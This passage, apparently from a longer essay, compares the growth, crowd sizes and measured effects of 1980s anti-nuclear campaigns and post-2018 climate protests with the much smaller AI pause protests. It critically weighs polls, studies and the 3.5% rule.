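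Their first test came in November 1980, when 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze supported it. Maar writes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan won the same day. If the two counts cover the same towns, the freeze also passed in every town that Reagan lost.

| Date | Result for the Freeze | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
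| November 1980 | Wins in 59 of 62 Massachusetts towns | Reagan's election |
| March 1982 | Wins in 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings | Arms build-up; officials talk of surviving a nuclear war |
| 12 June 1982 | 500,000 to 1 million march in New York | Stalled arms talks; best-selling books on nuclear war |
| 5 August 1982 | Loses in the House of Representatives by two votes | White House campaign against the freeze |
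| Autumn 1982 | Wins in 9 of 10 states | Midterm elections |
| 4 May 1983 | Wins in the House, 278 to 149 | Reagan's plan for missile defence, announced in March |
| November 1984 | Supported by the losing presidential candidate's party | Reagan's re-election |

Wittner puts attendance at the New York rally at nearly a million, and *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (Politics Outdoors, 2012) puts it at one million. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) notes other estimates ranging from 500,000 to 750,000. The Freeze also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

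Maar attributes the Freeze campaign's sudden growth largely to Reagan's policies. By early 1982, more than half of respondents in one poll thought Reagan took risks with nuclear weapons. His officials added to the alarm. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, said that with enough shovels to dig shelters, "everyone is going to make it". The Freeze had good organisers, but the administration's policies and statements also brought it many supporters.

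Support for a freeze was high from early on. Wittner reports an average of 72% for and 20% against in five polls from 1983, almost the same as in six polls from 1982. In a Newsweek poll from March 1982, 60% supported a freeze although 43% had not heard of the campaign, so at least a few people must have supported a freeze without knowing about the movement. The campaign may have changed few minds, and its main achievement was probably turning existing support into votes.

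In 1982, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a nuclear freeze, and around 60% of those who voted supported it. In polls, about 78% of people who took a side supported it. Some of the 18-point gap may reflect who turned out, but the administration had also campaigned hard for a "no" vote. A poll lead for an AI pause would probably shrink in the same way if opponents spent money against it.

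In August 1982, the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze resolution with a milder one, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*. The next May, after the midterm elections had brought in new members, the House passed a weakened freeze resolution with 278 votes. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as non-binding and reported that Reagan's supporters had added a condition under which a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed. Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the final text neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor totally repudiated it. Reagan called it "greatly improved" but declined to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate then rejected a similar resolution. An evaluator who counted the 278 House votes as support for Forsberg's original proposal would overstate its support.

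### A film with 100 million viewers

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million of the roughly 234 million Americans watched it, according to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023). That is about 43% of the population, far more than any AI campaign has reached. Nuclear freeze groups obtained early copies and organised viewing parties. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear doctors' group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast, Overpeck writes.

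The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research on the film in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more often, though this effect faded within several weeks, and they became more pessimistic about surviving one. But studies repeatedly found no effect on which nuclear policies they preferred. The studies used samples ranging from classrooms to the whole country and questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast.

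If the film had won over a tenth of its viewers, support would have risen by about four points. A single poll that found no change, such as the George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites, could have missed a rise that small. The agreement among many studies is much stronger evidence. However, Fiske reports that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so the film had few people left to convert.

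Salience rose both among people who had watched the film and among those who had not. Fiske concludes that the publicity caused the rise, rather than the film itself. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore have missed most of the rise.

Few people acted on what they had seen in the film, though some called anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information. Overpeck reports that White House operators needed a day to count their calls, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Fiske found that activists differed from other Americans less in their opinions than in how often they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed they could help prevent it. The film did not address policy or what viewers could do.

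Reagan may have been the film's most important viewer. He saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But in the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent", and the new missiles still went to Europe. The film may have strengthened his feelings, but it can't have started the change in his rhetoric, because he had already been saying for over a year that nobody could win a nuclear war.

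### Did the movements change arms policy?

According to the University of Notre Dame (2025), progress on limiting nuclear arms has usually resulted from protest and organised advocacy. Wittner and Maar argue this in detail for the 1980s, and *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of Maar's later book, largely agrees with them.

Their best evidence comes from inside the White House. Maar quotes a memo of 16 April 1982 in which an official, Red Cavaney, warned that the movement was "rapidly gaining momentum" and advised against deriding its supporters. In a radio address the next day, Wittner records, Reagan told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." His staff had probably drafted the speech before they read the memo, but the two documents show that the White House was choosing its words with protesters in mind. Reagan attacked the movement again that autumn, claiming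 that foreign agents had helped to start the Freeze, so the friendlier language was partly tactical.

The evidence on policy is more mixed. In November 1981, Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. History News Network reports that Richard Burt of the State Department joked to an activist over a drink that evening that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The account also quotes an explanation that the offer was "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism". Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis as saying that most observers at the time thought Reagan expected the Soviets to refuse, but the treaty he and Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished this class of missile. If protest prompted the offer, the credit belongs mainly to Europeans, who had just held marches of about 250,000 people each in Bonn and London, while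 the Freeze was still mostly a local movement.

Others give the movements little credit. ZNetwork quotes George Bush as saying that Reagan's military build-up destroyed the Soviet Union, and that listening to "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. Maar describes another objection, made by historians such as Paul Lettow, who portray Reagan as a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons. If they are right, he might have sought deep cuts without any protests. The timing also supports the sceptics. The missiles arrived in November 1983, weeks after CND's largest march, and the treaty came four years later, when the Freeze had dwindled and the Soviet Union had a new leader.

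Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him as saying his thinking had absorbed the demands of anti-war organisations. Gorbachev probably meant it, but he had good reason to flatter Western peace groups. A remark Reagan made to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in autumn 1983 is harder to dismiss. Reagan said that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark links his interest in a deal to political pressure, although the Freeze was only one source of that pressure.

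The movements very probably changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war, and they plausibly influenced his 1981 offer. The evidence that they caused the later treaty is much weaker. At a Wilson Center event, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly agreed with Wittner's argument but disagreed with him on important points. The Foreign Policy Association notes that the global freeze the Freeze movement had asked for did not follow.

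### Rules for a fair benchmark

A fair comparison between an AI march and the New York rally of 1982 starts by counting time from each movement's founding, because the organisers of one may have had much longer to prepare, and by dividing crowd sizes by the country's population.

| Protest | Months since founding | Crowd | Marchers per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CND's Easter march, 1959 | 13 | 60,000 | About 1,150 |
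| CND's Easter march, 1961 | 37 | 150,000 | About 2,800 |
| The Freeze's New York rally, 1982 | 26 | 500,000 to 1 million | About 2,100 to 4,300 |

The movements' ages are counted from CND's first public meeting and from Forsberg's Call. The London AI march of February 2026, held 33 months after PauseAI began, drew about four people per million. Even after adjusting for population and movement age, CND's 1959 march was more than 250 times larger.

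But part of this difference comes from treating the anti-nuclear campaigns as new. CND absorbed an existing committee against nuclear tests, along with its organiser, Peggy Duff. Forsberg had been speaking to peace groups since 1975, and the groups that published her Call already had members and staff across the country. Measured from 1975, the Freeze took about seven years to reach its New York rally. PauseAI began as an online chat server, though Pull the Plug has a founder with experience in Extinction Rebellion. An evaluator should either compare only new organisations or, for both movements, include the years when earlier networks were active.

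Comparisons with CND's second rise need the same care. Its Hyde Park rally took place almost four years after NATO's missile decision, but more than 25 years after CND's launch. Comparing PauseAI's membership in its third year with CND's in 1982 would set a new group against an old one that already had a name, a symbol and branches.

The comparison should also include movements that failed, because people mostly remember the successful ones. President Lyndon Johnson suggested a nuclear freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield proposed one in 1979, before Forsberg's Call, but neither started a mass movement. In Britain, some CND members set up a committee to run candidates for Parliament. It won 1,534 votes in two constituencies in 1964, and a successor group won 163 in another election two years later. CND had only 2,120 members in 1970, twelve years after its launch. Anyone who judged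 it then would probably have called it a failure.

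## Growth and measured effects of the climate protests since 2018

On 20 August 2018, Greta Thunberg, a 15-year-old Swede, skipped school to sit alone outside her country's parliament and demand action on climate change. Thirteen months later, the organisers of a global climate strike claimed four million participants in a single day. In Britain, the civil disobedience group Extinction Rebellion (XR) launched in October 2018 and blocked roads in central London for ten days in April 2019. The school strikes and XR both grew much faster than the AI campaigns have. Researchers have also measured the effects of climate protests on public opinion.

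### From one striker to millions

Three sources give similar estimates of turnout at the first very large school strike, on 15 March 2019, but all three probably rely on reports from the strikers' own local groups. *From Sweden to India, school climate strikes have gone global* (Fleming, 2019) gives 1.5 million students. *Protest for a future* (Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, 2019), a survey of marchers in 13 European cities, gives more than 1.6 million people. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) repeats the organisers' figure of more than 1.4 million in 128 countries.

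The organisers claim on their website, Global Climate Strike, that 7.6 million people joined 6,135 actions between 20 and 27 September 2019. For the 20th alone, the campaign group 350.org announced *Over 4 million join the global climate strike*. Participation was therefore almost five times that of the March strike if the whole week counts, but only about two and a half times if single days are compared. Anyone who marched on both Fridays may be counted twice in the weekly total. The September strike also invited adults, while the March one was mainly for schoolchildren.

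For 20 September, Global Climate Strike lists 1.4 million participants in Germany, 400,000 in Britain and 180,000 in France. It calls its approach conservative because it left out many events, but the figures are still organisers' estimates.

XR's numbers are less certain. More than a thousand people came to its launch in Parliament Square on 31 October 2018, and organisers estimated that about 6,000 blocked five London bridges that November. Nobody knows how many took part in the April 2019 occupation. Organisers claimed tens of thousands, and Kenward and Brick think the more than 1,000 arrests make that claim more credible. An analysis they cite suggests that the occupation caused more local XR groups to form and that growth later slowed.

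The Martens Centre (2024), a think tank linked to Europe's centre-right parties, argues that pandemic lockdowns destroyed the momentum of both movements. Lockdowns clearly stopped mass marches. One global strike during the pandemic had 1,068 actions in 68 countries, according to the University of Vienna's *Scientists for Future become more active*. It was the largest since the pandemic began, but had only about a sixth as many actions as September 2019. XR's trouble began earlier, though. In October 2019, five months before Britain's first lockdown, its activists stopped trains at Canning Town, in a poor part of east London, and Kenward and Brick write that this probably damaged its popularity.

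The public already knew about climate change when both groups started. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign had helped win the Climate Change Act in 2008, and organisers counted over 300,000 people at a climate march in New York in 2014. The activist network Rising Up! had run other campaigns before it started XR. Thunberg did start alone, but most of the pupils who joined her had probably learned about global warming at school, whereas few people in 2023 had learned anything about superintelligence.

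### Britain in spring 2019

XR's occupation lasted from 15 to 25 April 2019. On 18 April, the BBC broadcast a documentary on climate change presented by David Attenborough, and Thunberg visited London a few days later. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May. The next day, the government's climate advisers recommended that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050, and this target became law on 27 June.

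Public concern jumped in the same weeks. YouGov regularly asks Britons to pick the three most important issues facing the country. Barasi (2019), in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*, reports that 9% chose the environment in late 2017, 17% in the last three polls before mid-April 2019, and 24% on 29 and 30 April. By 5 June it was 27%, according to YouGov. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, gives a figure of 29% "immediately after" the protests in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). That would be a rise of 12 points from the 17% before the protests, compared with seven points in the poll taken closest to them.

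Some of the increase came earlier. HuffPost UK's *Poll Reveals Voters See Climate Change As More Important Than The Economy* puts the environment at 17% "last summer", which presumably means 2018. If so, nearly all of the rise from 9% to 17% happened before XR existed and before Thunberg was famous. A government survey in March 2019 also found the highest concern about climate change since its series began in 2013. XR's bridge blockades and the first school strikes might have contributed to that record, but the April occupation came too late to affect it.

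The speed of the April jump still needs explaining. Barasi had studied how British concern responded to United Nations conferences, scientific reports, extreme weather and protests between 2006 and 2014, and found only one change as fast, after the floods of winter 2013–14. That time, concern halved within two weeks once the weather improved. In 2019 it was still rising in June, perhaps because the emergency declaration and the debate over the new target kept climate change in the news.

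Kenward and Brick think the timing suggests that XR was primarily responsible. But the documentary and Thunberg's visit fell within the same ten days, so the timing fits all three. Their own survey is a better test, because they asked the same people before, during and after the occupation. They began with 832 adults, of whom 442 were left by the last wave. The share who had heard of XR rose from 9% to 48% during the occupation and was 50% afterwards. (The 9% may be slightly too low. Interviewing overlapped with the first two days of the protest, and the researchers left out 30 people from those days who had heard of XR. Including them would give about 12%.)

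Environmental concern rose by 0.06 of a standard deviation during the occupation and by 0.16 after it, both small changes. It rose about as much among people who had not heard of Extinction Rebellion (XR) as among those who had just learned of it. If XR had caused the rise, one would expect a larger rise in the second group, although people in the first group could have seen the blocked roads on television without remembering who blocked them.

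The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,441 people in the first two days of the protest. They showed each person a BBC report on the protest, a Daily Mail article, XR's own video or, as a control, a clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the first three raised environmental concern on average. XR's video raised support for disruptive protest by 0.6 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, but raised people's intention to take part in activism by only 0.1. XR paid for the research and Kenward was a member, so the researchers deserve credit for publishing so many results that XR would not have hoped for.

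*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022), by Kountouris and Williams, used a large household survey that happened to be under way that April. Kenward and Brick report that the study found less opposition to national climate measures after the protest. This comparison also can't separate the effect of the protest from that of the documentary.

XR probably deserves some credit for the emergency declaration. Declaring an emergency was part of its first demand, and Parliament did so six days after the occupation ended. The opposition Labour Party proposed the motion and MPs approved it without a vote, so Global Citizen is wrong to write that the protests pressured the government into voting for it. The declaration had no legal force. XR and the school strikers probably also helped to spread the phrases "climate emergency" and "climate crisis". Searches for them rose by 2,000% in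 2019, with spikes around major acts of civil disobedience, according to an article in Big Issue by the director of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. Hardly anyone had used either phrase before, so the rise started from a very low level.

The case for crediting the protests with the net-zero law is much weaker. The government had asked its advisers about such a target on 15 October 2018, two weeks before XR's launch. The law needed only a short amendment to the 2008 Act, which already required an 80% cut by 2050. XR was demanding net zero by 2025. Theresa May, who had announced her resignation as prime minister, had her own reasons to want a lasting achievement. The protests may have made the target easier to pass, but crediting them with the law itself would require evidence that the government would otherwise have rejected or delayed its advisers' recommendation.

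### Surveys around later protests

Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys around the protests of April 2022, when XR and Just Stop Oil blocked oil depots and other sites. Each survey questioned a different group of about 2,000 people. Only 18% supported Just Stop Oil's protests and 56% opposed them, but Social Change Lab reports no significant change in support for Just Stop Oil's goals, concern about climate change, or awareness of the harm done by fossil fuels.

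The only encouraging result for campaigners was a rise from 8.7% to 11.3% in the share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism. The underlying change had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. "Activism" also included talking to friends about the environment, and people did not become significantly more willing to volunteer, donate or break the law. The lab suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew news coverage away from the protests, and that concern about climate change was already too high to rise much.

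A better-known survey by the same group, Social Change Lab, covered 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on the M25, the motorway around London. Activists climbed gantries over the road for five days in November 2022. Among those surveyed, support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek and colleagues later published the study in a journal. Researchers call this a radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one more popular. James Ozden, a co-author of the study, described it to Grist as "a good-cop, bad-cop approach".

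The United Nations climate conference COP27 overlapped with the protests, and the researchers accept that it may explain the overall rise. They base their case on the narrower finding that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also came to support Friends of the Earth more (p = 0.007). Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 of a point of extra support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 of a point. If both figures are in the survey's own units, this link accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, and about two-thirds of the rise came from something else.

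Even that third may not all be an effect of the protests. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not randomly assigned, and people who noticed it more may have been following climate news more closely that week. The researchers reply that if COP27 coverage were the cause, greater awareness should have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. That is a fair point, but the lack of any such link is disappointing for a campaign that wanted to change policy. The researchers add that asking about the two groups back to back may have sharpened the contrast, and that the effect may work best in large movements where people can tell the radicals from the moderates. Few people could yet tell radical AI groups from moderate ones.

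Both reports convert a rise of 2.6 percentage points into about 1.7 million people, which is right only if children are included. Among Britain's roughly 54 million adults, the rise would be about 1.4 million.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed the group for its whole three years. They found that the group had no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or about new oil and gas licences, which it wanted to ban. Opinion briefly moved against a ban in summer 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues blame the 2023 shift on the government's arguments about energy security. Davis and Finnerty have belonged to other groups that use civil disobedience.

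In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 (7%) could say roughly what it wanted. Only about 14% of newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Even so, the number of articles about licensing rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues think the two increases were probably connected. Just Stop Oil ended its protests in 2025, claiming victory because the new Labour government had stopped issuing licences. Berglund and colleagues write that it is impossible to say whether the parties would have taken different positions without the campaign.

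### Evidence that protests can backfire

The clearest negative result comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment in which 8,001 people were shown either no protest or one of four, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme tactics reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax, with larger drops for more extreme tactics. There was no sign of a radical flank effect.

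Other experiments found that protests harmed only the activists' image. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics lowered participants' opinion of the protesters but not their support for climate action. University of Copenhagen (2025) reports that reading about a blocked Danish motorway or an interrupted British snooker match did not change people's concern about climate change or their willingness to act.

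Results may depend on which protest and which article researchers pick. Vandeweerdt and Kenward reduce this problem in their post *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. They collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and tested a random sample of 100, weighted towards those with more readers. The results are preliminary, but the method comes closer than the others to reflecting what the public reads.

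Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* summarises a Yale review of 50 studies as showing that climate activism generally works. This is more optimistic than the surveys above, which suggest British protests did little to change opinion on climate policy in either direction. Most AI protests so far have been legal marches, so the French warning applies less to them. But the positive findings may not apply either, because they mostly concern groups the public had heard of. About 92% of people in the motorway study knew of Just Stop Oil, whereas no pollster seems to have asked how many people have heard of PauseAI.

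### AI protests beside older movements of the same age

The table below measures the age of the AI protests from PauseAI's appearance in May 2023, and the age of each other movement from its own launch. It makes the older movements look better than they should because it doesn't account for earlier networks.

| Months since launch | AI protests | Anti-nuclear protests | Climate protests |
|---|---|---|---|
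| 5–7 | About 20, London, November 2023 | No large march | 1.4 to 1.6 million worldwide, March 2019; tens of thousands, XR in London, April 2019 (organisers) |
| 12–13 | About 20, London, May 2024 | 60,000, CND march, 1959 | 4 million worldwide, including 400,000 in Britain, September 2019 (organisers) |
| 25–26 | About 75, London, June 2025 | 500,000 to 1 million, Freeze rally in New York, 1982 | No comparable count, because of the pandemic |
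| 33–37 | About 300, London, February 2026 | 150,000, CND march, 1961 | No comparable count |

When each campaign was about a year old, CND's march was 3,000 times the size of London's AI protest, and the British school strike was 20,000 times the size of the AI protest. Including other cities would make little difference, since 20 people in each of the 14 cities where PauseAI protested that month would total only 280. After three years, AI marches in London still drew only hundreds of people.

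CND's march was 3,000 times the size of the AI protests at about one year and 500 times at about three. The ratio shrank because the AI protests grew fifteenfold while CND's march grew two and a half times, but the absolute gap more than doubled. Fifteenfold growth is easier from a base of 20 people, and about half of February's marchers came through Pull the Plug.

The table shows that AI protests have not grown like the most famous movements of the past 70 years. It can't show whether they are doing badly for a protest movement, because it leaves out the movements that stayed small. Rising Up! ran other campaigns before XR that few people could name today, and other teenagers must have protested alone outside public buildings, as Thunberg did, without starting a movement. A fairer comparison would list every protest group founded in Britain in a given year, such as 2010, and record its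 largest march three years later. Nobody seems to have done this, but the typical figure might well be zero, and a march of 300 might be near the top.

Headcount is also a poor guide to press coverage. XR's march in April 2023 drew at least 100 times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's actions got more coverage that month, according to Berglund and colleagues.

### The 3.5% rule

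XR's founders drew on research by political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) popularised their finding that nonviolent protests involving at least 3.5% of the population had never failed to bring about change. In Britain today, 3.5% is about 2.4 million people, or 8,000 times the size of the February march.

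Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, has since called the rule a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, so passing 3.5% does not guarantee success. It isn't necessary either, since most nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached it. The political scientist Alexei Anisin has also argued that the original data left out failed nonviolent uprisings, according to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*. That omission would make any level of participation look more effective than it is.

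The rule also does not account for how a movement reaches that size. Commons Library quotes Chenoweth's view that the people in the streets are usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader support behind them. If so, when 3.5% of a country's people march, its government was probably already in trouble, and bringing out the same number by hiring buses and musicians would not have the same effect.

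Robson's examples are the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and of Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia. In cases like these, a huge crowd can show soldiers, police and officials that the ruler is finished, and the ruler falls when they stop obeying orders. An AI company's engineers could stop it by refusing to work, but a crowd of other people could not. Success is also harder to define, because a ruler either leaves or stays, while a government can answer a demand for a pause with an inquiry or a weaker law. And even if 2.4 million people marched in London and the British government gave in, it could not order companies in California or China to stop.

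Protests in democracies have already drawn crowds close to the threshold. On 15 February 2003, up to two million people, about 3.4% of the British population, marched in London against invading Iraq, by the organisers' estimate. The police estimate was 750,000, or 1.3%. Britain joined the invasion the next month. Germany's climate strike of September 2019 drew about 1.7% of the population, again by the organisers' estimate. The German government announced climate measures the same day, but the strikers condemned them as far too weak. The government had negotiated the measures before anyone counted the crowd, so only the earlier strikes could have influenced them.
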